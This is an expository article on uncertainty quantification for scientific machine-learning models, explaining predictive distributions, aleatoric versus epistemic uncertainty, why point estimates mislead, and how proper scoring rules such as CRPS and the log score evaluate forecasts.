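# Uncertainty quantification for scientific machine-learning models: why predictive distributions matter more than point estimates

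## Predictive distributions, point estimates and the sources of uncertainty

Scientific machine learning uses models fitted to data to predict physical, biological and engineering quantities that people would otherwise measure or compute from theory. For example, a mapping team trains a neural network on satellite images of places where foresters have measured the trees, then uses it to map tree height across a whole country. In particle physics, a network can replace a slow calculation of scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a collision is. Researchers call such a fast replacement a surrogate. A forecasting model uses today's weather to predict tomorrow's wind speed at a wind farm.

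In all of these cases, the model can return either one number or probabilities for all the values the quantity might take. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), treat this as the main difference between classical models and models with uncertainty. Uncertainty quantification is the study of how to obtain these probabilities and how far to trust them.

### From one number to a distribution

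As a hypothetical example, the model might return a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve with a mean of 20 m and a standard deviation of 3 m for the height of one tree on the map and any others that look like it from above. This curve is the predictive distribution, which describes how likely the model considers each possible height, given the image. The mean, 20 m, is a point estimate. The median is also 20 m because the curve is symmetric. For a lopsided curve, the mean and median differ, and the point estimate depends on which one the modeller trained the model to predict.

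The density is the height of the curve at a given value, in probability per metre. At 20 m it is 0.133 per metre, so the tree has about a 13% chance of being between 19.5 and 20.5 m tall. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. Here the 10% quantile is 16.2 m and the 90% quantile is 23.8 m. These two quantiles bound an 80% prediction interval, a range that should contain the true height with 80% probability (its nominal level). The curve also shows that the tree has about a 5% chance of being taller than 25 m, which cannot be calculated from the single value of 20 m.

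None of this guarantees that the probabilities are right. Checking them requires observed outcomes and tools such as proper scoring rules, which are used to score a whole distribution against what happened.

### A future observation and a parameter

From the same data, 14 to 26 m and 19.4 to 20.6 m can both be correct 95% intervals. They concern different things.

Suppose foresters measure 100 trees of one kind and find an average height of 20 m, and they already know that single trees scatter around the true mean with a standard deviation σ of 3 m. The true mean is a parameter, a fixed quantity in the model that nobody observes directly. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the textbook 95% confidence interval for it as the average plus or minus 1.96σ/√N, where N is the number of measurements, which here is 20 ± 0.6 m. An interval for the next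 tree must also allow for the scatter of single trees, so its half-width is 1.96σ√(1 + 1/N), or 5.9 m. With 10,000 trees, the interval for the mean shrinks to ± 0.06 m, while the interval for the next tree stays at about ± 5.9 m.

A forester who used the narrow interval to predict the next tree would be wrong about 85% of the time. One who used the wide interval to estimate the mean would find a true mean of 15 m plausible, although the measured average is almost 17 standard errors above it.

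Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, define "construct drift" as computing uncertainty for one object and then using it to support a conclusion about another. They contrast predicting when a battery will fail with estimating the gravitational constant from cosmological data. The battery forecast has to support decisions about risk and is judged by how often such forecasts prove correct, while the estimate of the constant has to support a claim about nature. They argue that construct drift is widespread in scientific machine learning, and they ask researchers to declare what they are estimating before reporting an interval for it.

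Prediction intervals are also easier to check than intervals for a parameter. As Haußmann and colleagues point out, one can wait for a new observation and see whether it falls inside the prediction interval, but the true parameter is not observed. The same software often produces both kinds of interval. A Gaussian process, a standard method that places probabilities on whole curves, gives one variance for the underlying curve at a point and a larger one for a noisy measurement there. The two variances differ by exactly the noise variance σ², and a plot of the narrower band can be mistaken for a forecast of new measurements.

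### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The spread in a prediction has more than one source. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the usual distinction between the two by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone might give 50% to each answer in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while nothing comparable would tell them how the coin will land.

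Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in outcomes that remains, for given inputs and a given class of models, however much data one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data or better modelling could reduce it. For example, a weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, which leaves mostly aleatoric uncertainty, or may put it at 20% on thin evidence, which adds epistemic uncertainty.

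Some Bayesians object that distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty has no practical use, since a person who must decide now faces the same total uncertainty whatever its source. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this for forced decisions, but they answer that people can often postpone a decision or collect data first, and then the kind of uncertainty matters a good deal.

The mathematics starts from a model with parameters θ, fitted to data D. For each setting of θ the model gives a distribution for the outcome y at input x. The data leave some settings more plausible than others, which Bayesian statistics expresses as a posterior distribution p(θ | D). Averaging over it gives the posterior predictive distribution:

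p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Its variance then splits in two by the law of total variance:

total variance = (average over θ of the variance of y given θ) + (variance over θ of the mean of y given θ)

Haußmann and colleagues label the first term aleatoric and the second epistemic. To see the terms at work, suppose the data have left three equally plausible parameter settings for the tree-height model, and that for one particular image they give these predictions:

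| Setting | Mean height | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 m | 2 m | 4 m² |
| B | 20 m | 3 m | 9 m² |
| C | 23 m | 4 m | 16 m² |

The aleatoric term is the average of the last column, (4 + 9 + 16)/3 = 9.67 m². For the epistemic term, the three means lie 3, 0 and 3 m from their average of 20 m, so their variance is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6 m². The total variance is 15.67 m², which gives a standard deviation of about 4 m. A real network may have millions of parameters, so Bayesian networks and deep ensembles (several networks trained separately) replace the integral with an average over a limited number of parameter settings.

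Only the variances add in this way. The square roots of the two terms are 3.1 m and 2.4 m, which add up to 5.5 m rather than 4 m. *Position* (2025) notes that even for a plain linear model, the prediction interval does not divide into a noise part plus an estimation part.

The 9.67 is an average over three possible descriptions of the noise, at most one of which is right. If further data single out setting A, the predictive variance falls to 4 m². If they single out C, it rises to 16 m², slightly above where it started, although the modeller now knows more. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li makes the underlying point about wind loads on buildings. The wind is random, but engineers fit their description of that randomness to historical records, so the description is itself uncertain. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues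 (2024) make the same criticism of the version of the split that uses entropy, another measure of spread. They argue that with finite data the "aleatoric" term is only an estimate of the uncertainty that unlimited data would leave, and that this estimate can be very poor.

### Four ways for a model to be wrong

The 6 m² measures only the disagreement among the three settings, which all share one form of model and one set of training data. If that form cannot represent the true relationship, the 6 m² does not include the resulting error.

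Haußmann and colleagues therefore break epistemic uncertainty into four parts. Each is a gap between two distributions.

| Part | The gap lies between | What reduces it | Physicists' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training variability | the network from one training run and the ideal fit to the same data | better optimisation, or combining several runs | statistical |
| Data variability | the ideal fit to this dataset and the best model of its class | more data, or more informative data | statistical |
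| Misspecification | the best model of its class and the true distribution | a larger model class or better assumptions | systematic |
| Domain shift | the true distribution where the training data arose and the one where the model is in use | new data, recalibration or expert knowledge | systematic |

On the tree-height map, training variability appears when a second run from a different random start gives 19 m instead of 20 m. Data variability appears when the foresters happen to have measured an unusual set of plots. A model is misspecified if it can only return a single bell curve but the forest has one old and one young generation of trees. Domain shift occurs when a model trained in Finland is used on Borneo. According to the paper, these sources interact, so nobody should expect to measure them separately and add them up, and whether an uncertainty estimate grows under domain shift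 depends on the method.

The last column of the table uses an older vocabulary. To physicists, statistical uncertainty comes from finite data or random fluctuation and shrinks as data accumulate. Systematic uncertainty comes from instruments, calibration or theory, and more data will not remove it unless someone corrects the underlying assumption. Haußmann and colleagues show that statistical uncertainty is not the same as aleatoric uncertainty, nor systematic the same as epistemic. Scarce data produce uncertainty that is statistical and epistemic, while a missing term in a theory produces uncertainty that is systematic and epistemic. They class intrinsic detector noise as systematic and aleatoric. They leave the combination of statistical and aleatoric empty, because the randomness of a single event does not shrink with sample size. In the forestry example, the ± 0.6 m on the mean shrinks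 as the foresters measure more trees, but the 3 m scatter of single trees does not.

Mistranslating between the vocabularies leads to errors. Trivedi and Nord observe that machine-learning models often treat calibration errors as random noise. But if the foresters' height sensor always reads 1 m too low, every prediction shifts down by 1 m and neither term of the variance grows. Trivedi and Nord also note that scientists sometimes mistake the variance from a Bayesian network, which describes the spread of plausible network parameters, for physical uncertainty. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, traces part of the confusion to the word "model". Machine-learning researchers usually use it to mean the trained network, or the family of functions it belongs to, because they seldom have much insight into the process that generated their data.

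### The dispute over the dividing line

All the definitions above assume that some uncertainty is reducible, and most of the criticism concerns what could reduce it. Engineers raised this issue early. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise, so the label depends on the modeller's options.

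New inputs can shift the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the 3 m scatter in tree height comes from a forest that is half spruce, averaging 22 m, and half birch, averaging 18 m, and that the satellite images do not separate the two. The difference between species accounts for 4 of the 9 m² of variance. Recording the species leaves 5 m² and lowers the standard deviation to 2.2 m, a reduction that more images of the same kind could not achieve. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example, in which two overlapping classes separate completely once a second feature is measured. However, an extra feature also raises epistemic uncertainty, according to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024), because it spreads the same data over a larger space with more empty regions.

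Changing the model class can also change how much uncertainty appears irreducible. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reports an experiment on an artificial classification problem with a curved boundary and a known true distribution. Networks with only one or two hidden units, trained on 20,000 examples, were more uncertain than the true distribution warranted. This excess would usually be attributed to noise because more data would not have reduced it, but wider networks removed it.

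*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) presents the hardest case for the textbook definition, which says that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with more training data. In its example, all the training data come from one region, where every label is a fair coin flip. The task is to predict a label in a second region, where every label equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that has no influence on the first region. A single sample from the second region would reveal the bit, but a million more from the first would provide no information about it. The uncertainty is due to a lack of knowledge, yet more of the usual data can't reduce it. Young proves that the textbook definition and the standard information-theoretic measure of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other in this case. He proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same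 data removes, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere can remove. The third category matters most for the Finnish model in Borneo.

Bickford Smith and colleagues would drop the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because researchers use each term for several different quantities. They start from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong, and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. With squared error as the loss, this is the variance of the predictive distribution. The reducible part is the amount by which one expects new data to reduce this uncertainty.

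Haußmann and colleagues accept that, for many practical sources of uncertainty, the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model class. A die roll, for example, is random only to someone who does not track the die's motion in detail. But they point out that in standard quantum mechanics the moment of a radioactive decay is random as a matter of physical law, and no richer model makes it predictable. The aleatoric category therefore includes both randomness that is irreducible for a chosen model and randomness that is irreducible in nature, and both contribute to the same term in the law of total variance.

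That reply justifies the absolute sense of "aleatoric" for decay counts and quantum measurements, but it hardly applies to tree heights, wind speeds or battery lives, where the remaining scatter comes mostly from factors that nobody measured or modelled. On the map, "3 m of aleatoric uncertainty" means 3 m given these satellite images and this kind of network, and a survey that recorded the tree species would reduce it.

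## What is lost when a prediction is a single number

If tree heights scatter by 3 m around a predicted 20 m, a map that gives only the 20 m leaves out that scatter, whatever its cause. The scatter matters when overestimates and underestimates have different consequences, when the prediction goes into a nonlinear formula, and when someone needs the probability of crossing a threshold. Using single numbers also distorts the pattern of high and low values on a map, and sometimes the predicted number is a value that could never occur.

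### The best number depends on the loss function

To train a model that returns one number, a modeller has to choose a loss function, which sets the penalty for each combination of prediction and outcome. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 8, so its mean is 3 and its median is 1. Under squared error, predicting the mean gives a lower average penalty than predicting the median (12.7 against 16.7). Under absolute error, the median gives the lower average penalty (2.7 against 3.3).

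The result for squared error holds in general because the expected penalty for predicting x is (x − mean)² + variance, which is smallest when x is the mean. Absolute error is a special case of the pinball loss, which charges α per unit when the outcome is above the prediction and 1 − α per unit when it is below. To find the best x, let F(x) be the probability that the outcome is below x, and raise x by a tiny amount dx. With probability F(x) the penalty grows by (1 − α)dx, and with probability 1 − F(x) it shrinks by α dx. The expected change is:

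[(1 − α)F(x) − α(1 − F(x))] dx = [F(x) − α] dx

So raising x improves the prediction while F(x) is below α and worsens it once F(x) exceeds α. The best prediction is therefore the α-quantile, which is the median when α = 0.5.

A predictive distribution is directly useful when a shortfall costs more than a surplus. For example, a hypothetical grid operator must book backup power for tomorrow, and the predictive distribution for the amount needed is Gaussian with a mean of 100 MW and a standard deviation of 20 MW. Each megawatt short costs €90 and each surplus megawatt costs €10. The best quantile to book depends only on the ratio of these costs. Its level is α = 90/(90 + 10) = 0.9, so the operator should book the 90% quantile, 125.6 MW. The expected cost is then about €351, compared with €798 for booking the mean. A second operator with equal costs should book 100 MW, and a third with costs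 of €99 and €1 should book 146.5 MW. All three can use the same predictive distribution, but a model trained to return only the 90% quantile is of little use to the second and third.

Evaluations go wrong in the same way when the score does not match the number that forecasters were trying to predict. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knew the true distribution each day and forecast its mean. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. A fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", also knew the distribution but chose the best number for each score.

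| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error relative to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The pessimist has a slightly lower, and therefore better, absolute error than the statistician, despite knowing nothing about the market. The prices are strongly skewed, with a median 0.455 times the mean, so absolute error penalises anyone who reports the mean. Gneiting concludes that anyone who requests a single number should either announce the score in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

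### Nonlinear formulas

A predicted quantity is often an input to another calculation. Suppose the biomass of a stand is proportional to height squared (a simplification), and its height has a mean of 20 m and a standard deviation of 5 m. Squaring the mean height gives 400, but the expected value of height squared is the square of the mean plus the variance, or 400 + 25 = 425. Using only the mean height therefore makes the biomass estimate about 6% too low, even though the mean height is exactly right.

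This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The mean of g(Y) is at least g evaluated at the mean of Y if g is convex (curves upwards), and at most that value if g is concave. *Jensen's Inequality and the Impact of Short-Term Environmental Variability* adds that the difference can be positive or negative if g is convex in some places and concave in others. When the spread of Y is modest, the difference is roughly half the variance times the second derivative of g at the mean. *Metabolic inequality in microbial communities* describes the same dependence on curvature and variance for predictions based on the average cell, and notes that skewness may matter too.

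*Performance in a variable world* describes an organism that spends 12 hours a day at 21°C and 12 hours at 31°C. Its average temperature is 26°C, but its average performance is lower than it would be at a constant 26°C, because the performance curve is concave (it bends downwards) over that range.

Predicting wind speed as a single number can substantially underestimate average power. The power carried by wind grows with the cube of its speed, so a forecast of 8 m/s with a standard deviation of 2 m/s implies 19% more power on average than a steady 8 m/s. But a turbine's output levels off at its rated capacity, so near that point a single-number forecast overestimates the turbine's average output.

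On other problems the effect is small. *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* (2026) describes a Brazilian project that converts predicted canopy height into carbon using a fitted curve proportional to height to the power 1.645. At 20 m the curve gives about 123 tonnes of carbon per hectare. A standard deviation of 5 m would raise the expected carbon by 3.3%. The map's typical error at the resolution of the carbon layer is 2.58 m, which would raise it by only 0.9%, because the increase grows with the square of the standard deviation.

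### Thresholds

Suppose a model predicts a mean tree height of 20 m at two sites, with standard deviations of 2 m at the first and 5 m at the second. If the distributions are normal, 25 m is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean at the first site and 1 at the second, so the chance of exceeding it is about 0.6% at the first and 16% at the second. If trees above 25 m could reach a power line, for example, that risk is about 26 times as high at the second site, but a map of the means shows 20 m for both.

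*Variability Matters* (Wensink, Ahrenfeldt and Möller, 2020) discusses what public health research loses by relying on means. It opens with the joke about the statistician who drowns in a river that is 50 cm deep on average, then gives four examples in which considering variability changes a conclusion based on the mean.

Adding a standard deviation to the map would help, but a mean and standard deviation don't determine the probability that a tree reaches a given height. With a mean of 20 m and a standard deviation of 5 m, the chance of reaching 30 m is 2.3% if the distribution is normal, but it could be anywhere from zero to 20% for other shapes. A modeller could avoid this problem by training a model to predict directly whether a tree exceeds 25 m, since the probability of a yes-or-no outcome is its mean. That works well for one fixed threshold, but someone who later asks about 28 m needs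 a new model.

### Why maps of predicted means are too smooth

When a model predicts the mean at every place on a map, the predictions vary less across the map than the true values do. By the law of total variance, the variance of the true values across the map is the variance of the predicted means plus the average variance remaining at each place. R² is the share of the total variance that the predictions explain, so the predictions' standard deviation is √R² times that of the true values.

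With R² = 0.76, the standard deviation of the predictions is 0.87 times that of the true values. A level two true standard deviations above average is therefore 2.29 of the predictions' standard deviations above it. If the true values and predictions are both normally distributed, 2.3% of places truly exceed that level, but only 1.1% are predicted to. At three true standard deviations, the shares are 0.13% and 0.03%, so the map shows nearly four-fifths fewer places above that level than there really are.

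Each prediction can still be the best available, and the true heights of places predicted to be 25 m may well average 25 m. But the average prediction for places with a true height of 25 m is closer to the overall mean, because some of them look like average places from above and get predictions near that mean. If true and predicted heights are jointly normal, a 1 m difference in true height corresponds to an average difference in predictions of only R² × 1 m, or 0.76 m.

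In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) trained networks on satellite images of about 69,000 survey clusters in 30 African countries to predict a wealth index from 0 to 100. R² was 0.74 to 0.76 on held-out data, but the predictions rose by only 0.79 points on average for each point of true wealth. So if an aid project raised wealth by 10 points, comparing predicted wealth with and without the project would show a gain of about 8, provided the prediction errors were unrelated to the project.

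Correcting this makes individual predictions less accurate. Pettersson and colleagues also trained networks with a loss that also penalizes the worst average error in any fifth of the wealth range. This raised the slope to 0.99 but cut R² to between 0.67 and 0.70. Another option is to estimate the slope on held-out data and divide the predictions by it. In their simulations, this changed the slope of estimated effects against true effects from 0.54 to 1.01. But the division also magnifies the noise in each prediction, by about 27% if the slope is 0.79. No single set of predictions is therefore best for both estimating the wealth of individual villages and comparing groups of villages.

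Forest maps show a more severe version. The model in *Wall-to-wall maps of canopy height and aboveground carbon across the Atlantic Forest* has an R² of 0.763 and an average error of only 0.19 m, but that average combines opposite errors. The model overestimates canopy below 10 m by 1.25 m on average and underestimates canopy above 40 m by 16.4 m. The R² explains only part of this underestimate. The tallest class averages about 45 m, some 29 m above the overall mean, so the normal calculation predicts a shortfall of (1 − 0.763) × 29, or about 7 m. The rest probably reflects satellite signals that stop responding in tall, dense forest and the scarcity of such forest, which makes up 0.1% of the test pixels. Training on absolute error may also contribute, since it favours the median over the mean. Two other network designs had similar errors. On the project's carbon curve, a height 36% too low,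 as in the tallest class, gives a carbon density 52% too low, far more than the 0.9% error from Jensen's inequality.

The height at which the problem starts varies between maps, and better models and data can raise it. *ECHOSAT* (2026), which presents a global height map, reports that errors grow substantially above 25 m in every map it compares, and its own predictions stop at roughly 45 m. In the Amazon, *Wall-to-Wall Amazon Forest Height Mapping* (2025) found that one earlier map's predictions bunched around 20 m, while its own model only slightly underestimated heights above 20 m. The best result comes from *Integrating national forest inventory, airborne lidar, and satellite imagery for wall-to-wall mapping* (2026). In field plots in the Pacific Northwest, its model was unbiased up to about 40 m and only 5 to 10 m too low at 50 m.

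More data of the same quality may not help, though. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, shows that for a linear model with one noisy input, the predictions shrink by a factor of

1 / (1 + (noise in the input / true spread of the input)²)

The factor given by this formula does not depend on the size of the training set. Ting applies the formula to a single feature in a star's spectrum. The factor is 0.99 when the true spread is ten times the noise, about 0.9 when it is three times the noise, and 0.5 when the two are equal, as in typical observations of distant stars. Ting calls this shrinkage a bias, and it is one for anyone studying the range of stellar properties. But the shrunken value is still the linear prediction with the smallest squared error when estimating one star's property from an equally noisy spectrum.

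Predictive distributions remove the conflict. Averaging each place's probability of exceeding a threshold gives an estimate of the share of places above it. In the normal example, this gives the correct 2.3% without changing the mean at any place.

### Means that cannot occur

Suppose a forest has equal numbers of young trees 10 m tall and old trees 30 m tall, and the two look the same in satellite images. A model trained to minimize squared error will predict 20 m everywhere, although no tree is 20 m tall.

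Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows*, argue that problems with several possible answers are common in science. One source is inverse problems, where researchers observe an effect and want to find its cause. If y = x² and y is 4, then x is 2 or −2. Their mean is 0, which would give y = 0. The paper uses a wavier function, for which some values of y have several possible causes. A network trained on squared error returned averages that matched none of them.

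Hidden variables have a similar effect. In another of the paper's experiments, a quantity x changes at the rate r + x², and the model's only input is the starting value of x, so r is hidden. When r is negative, x can settle at a stable value, and when r is positive, x always grows without bound. The network trained on squared error predicted a path between these two outcomes, which the system does not follow for either sign of r.

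When a model takes its own predictions as input, the effects of averaging over possible outcomes accumulate. Guilhoto and colleagues trained networks on noisy observations of the Lorenz system, three equations whose chaotic paths trace out two lobes. A network trained on squared error produced paths that drifted outwards from the lobes. The researchers then replaced its output with that of a mixture density network, which returns several weighted bell curves, and kept the rest of the architecture. This reduced a standard measure of the distance between the simulated and true sets of points by a factor of about 28.

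A predictive distribution can still mislead if it has the wrong shape. For the forest with two generations, a Gaussian with the correct mean (20 m) and standard deviation (10 m) peaks at 20 m and assigns 38% probability to heights between 15 and 25 m, where there are no trees. Guilhoto and colleagues make the same criticism of Gaussian processes and of deep ensembles trained on squared error, whose predictions still cluster around the mean.

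### When one number is enough

Many uses need only the mean. A landowner who earns a fixed price per tonne of timber and cares only about average income can multiply the price by the expected tonnage, however uncertain the tonnage is. The correct means for a thousand stands also add up to the correct mean of their total, even if the errors are correlated. Medians don't add up this way, so a map from a model trained on absolute error can give a wrong total even if every median on it is right. The spread of the total is harder to estimate, as the later discussion of carbon totals explains.

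Researchers often have a small sample with measured outcomes and a much larger one with only model predictions. Prediction-powered inference combines the two, using the measured sample to correct the model's errors. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) extends this method to use whole predictive distributions and works out exactly when their means are enough. For estimating an average, or the coefficients of a linear or logistic regression, keeping only the means loses nothing as long as the rest of the distribution gives no further help in predicting the expected outcome. This condition always holds when the predicted mean is correct.

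A flawed mean prediction may not be enough on its own. If a model tends to predict too low when its distribution is wide, the width helps to correct the mean. In three applications (wine ratings, forest cover types and the politeness of messages), the method using full distributions gave shorter confidence intervals than methods based on point predictions, with coverage close to the nominal level. Unordered categories, such as types of forest cover, have no meaningful average, so the method needs the probability of each one.

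A single number is also enough when the spread is too small to affect the result, or when the prediction has only one use, with known costs. The first grid operator, for instance, needs only a good 90% quantile.

A stronger objection to predictive distributions is that they can be wrong, and a user who trusts a wrong one may do worse than a user who has only the mean. Even simple statistical models have this problem. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2021) discusses the "plug-in" method, which estimates the parameters from data and then treats the estimates as exact. For example, a forester who measures the heights of five trees might use their average plus or minus 1.96 sample standard deviations as a 95% prediction interval for the next tree's height. If heights are normally distributed, this interval contains the next height only about 85% of the time,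 and reaching 95% would take about 3.04 standard deviations. The error in coverage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of measurements. The paper also describes a correction that simulates new datasets from the fitted model and checks how often the intervals miss, which makes the error shrink in proportion to 1/n² instead.

Whether it is worse to overstate or understate the spread depends on how the prediction is used. Suppose the grid operator's model has the right mean but overstates the standard deviation fourfold, at 80 MW instead of 20. The operator would book 202.5 MW at an expected cost of about €1,025, which is more than the €798 expected from booking the mean. If the model instead understates the standard deviation fourfold, at 5 MW, the operator would book 106.4 MW at an expected cost of about €582, still less than booking the mean. For thresholds, understating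 the spread is the more dangerous error. At the site where the standard deviation is really 5 m, a model that reports 2 m would give a 0.6% probability of trees above 25 m, when the true probability is 16%.

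## How a predictive distribution is scored and checked

One outcome cannot show whether a predictive distribution is right. If a model predicts a tree's height with a mean of 20 m and a standard deviation of 3 m, and the tree turns out to be 24 m tall, the distribution may have been correct, too narrow or too wide. An evaluation needs many forecasts and their outcomes, from cases that were not in the training data. Many methods also train a network by minimising one of the scores used for evaluation.

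### Calibration and sharpness

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that forecasters make their distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so checking it requires outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are, which depends only on the forecasts.

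Sharpness alone does not make a forecast good, since a single number is the sharpest possible forecast. Neither does calibration, as Gneiting and colleagues show by simulating four forecasters over 10,000 days. Each day's outcome has a standard deviation of 1 around that day's mean, and the mean itself varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1. The ideal forecaster knows each day's mean. The climatological forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, which has a variance of 2, and reports it every day. The unfocused forecaster mixes the correct distribution with a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random. Hamill's forecaster issues one of three forecasts at random each day. One is 0.5 too high, one is 0.5 too low, and one has the right mean but too much spread.

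| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

All four forecasters have coverage close to 90%. The climatological forecaster is properly calibrated, but its forecast never changes, so it is no help in predicting whether tomorrow will be windier than today. The last two columns are penalties, and the ideal forecaster has the lowest in both.

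### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule S(F, y) assigns a penalty to the predictive distribution F when the outcome is y. Some authors use rewards instead, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work uses penalties. A rule is proper if, when outcomes really come from a distribution G, no other forecast F has a lower expected penalty than G:

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)], where Y has distribution G

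A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when outcomes are drawn from any distribution G, G is the only forecast that minimizes the expected score. Someone who believes G then has no reason to report anything else.

The log score is −log f(y), where f is the predictive density. To see that it is proper, let g be the true density and compare the expected penalties:

E[−log f(Y)] − E[−log g(Y)] = −E[log(f(Y)/g(Y))] ≥ −log E[f(Y)/g(Y)] ≥ 0

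The first inequality is Jensen's and holds because the logarithm is concave. The second holds because the expectation of f(Y)/g(Y) under g is the integral of f over the values where g is positive, which is at most 1. The difference is zero only if f and g are the same distribution.

The logarithm is essential because scoring a forecast by its density at the outcome can reward dishonesty. Suppose outcomes are standard normal. A forecaster who honestly reports that distribution scores 0.28 on average. One who reports a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5 scores 1 in 38% of cases and 0 otherwise, for a higher average of 0.38.

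Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, showed how badly scoring by raw density can mislead, using 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from an ensemble of five weather-model runs, and the typical error of the ensemble mean was 1.55 times the typical spread of the runs. Gneiting and Raftery turned each ensemble into a normal distribution, multiplied its standard deviation by a constant factor, and looked for the factor with the best average score. The best factor was 1.62 for the CRPS and 2.41 for the log score. For the raw density it was 0.05, which would make distributions that were already too narrow 20 times narrower.

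The CRPS and the log score can disagree here, although both are proper, because propriety guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score, and the true distribution was not among the candidates. A larger factor probably gives a better log score because five runs sometimes agree closely by chance, and the log score then heavily penalises an outcome many standard deviations away.

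The log score also has a problem with rounded data. If foresters record heights to the nearest metre, a model can improve its log score without limit by placing ever narrower spikes of density on the whole numbers. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting competition.

### CRPS and the interval score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids densities by using F(z), the predicted probability that the outcome is at most z:

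CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from F. The integral adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities at every threshold. The version with draws is easier to compute from an ensemble. It also shows that the CRPS has the units of the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. We can therefore score a map of single heights and a map of height distributions on the same scale, in metres.

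For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, write z = (y − μ)/σ, with φ and Φ for the standard normal density and cumulative probability. Then:

CRPS = σ [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

When a forecaster gives only a central prediction interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, the interval score applies:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval, if y is outside)

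The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses for the interval's two ends, multiplied by 2/α. For a 90% interval (α = 0.1), each metre of width adds 1 to the score, and each metre by which the observation falls outside the interval adds 20.

The table compares three forecasts centred on 0: normal distributions with standard deviations 1 and 2, and the single number 0.

| Forecast | CRPS if y = 0 | CRPS if y = 2 | Log score if y = 0 | Log score if y = 2 | 90% interval score if y = 0 | 90% interval score if y = 2 |
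|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, SD 1 | 0.23 | 1.45 | 0.92 | 2.92 | 3.29 | 10.39 |
| Normal, SD 2 | 0.47 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 2.11 | 6.58 | 6.58 |
| Single number 0 | 0 | 2 | none | none | 0 | 40 |

The single number has the best CRPS when the outcome is 0, and the wide distribution has the best CRPS when the outcome is 2. But if outcomes follow the normal distribution with standard deviation 1, that distribution has the best average CRPS, at 0.56, compared with 0.66 for the wide one and 0.80 for the single number.

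When an outcome is far from the forecast, the CRPS grows in proportion to the distance, whereas the log score of a normal forecast grows with its square. For a normal forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an outcome of 5 gives a CRPS of 4.4 and a log score of 13.4. A few faulty sensor readings can therefore dominate an average log score. But if the distant outcomes are real, a user worried about rare events may want the heavier penalty.

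Judging intervals by coverage and average width alone can favour the wrong ones. Gneiting and Raftery compared three kinds of 95% interval for a simulated process whose spread changes over time. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The narrowest kind had an average width of 3.79, against 4.00 for intervals from the true distribution, because it shrank to a point when the uncertainty was highest. Its interval score was 10.64, worse than the 9.55 for the true intervals.

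### Four checks of calibration

Modellers can use a score to rank forecasts, but not to find what needs fixing. Calibration checks are more useful for diagnosis, although each can miss serious errors.

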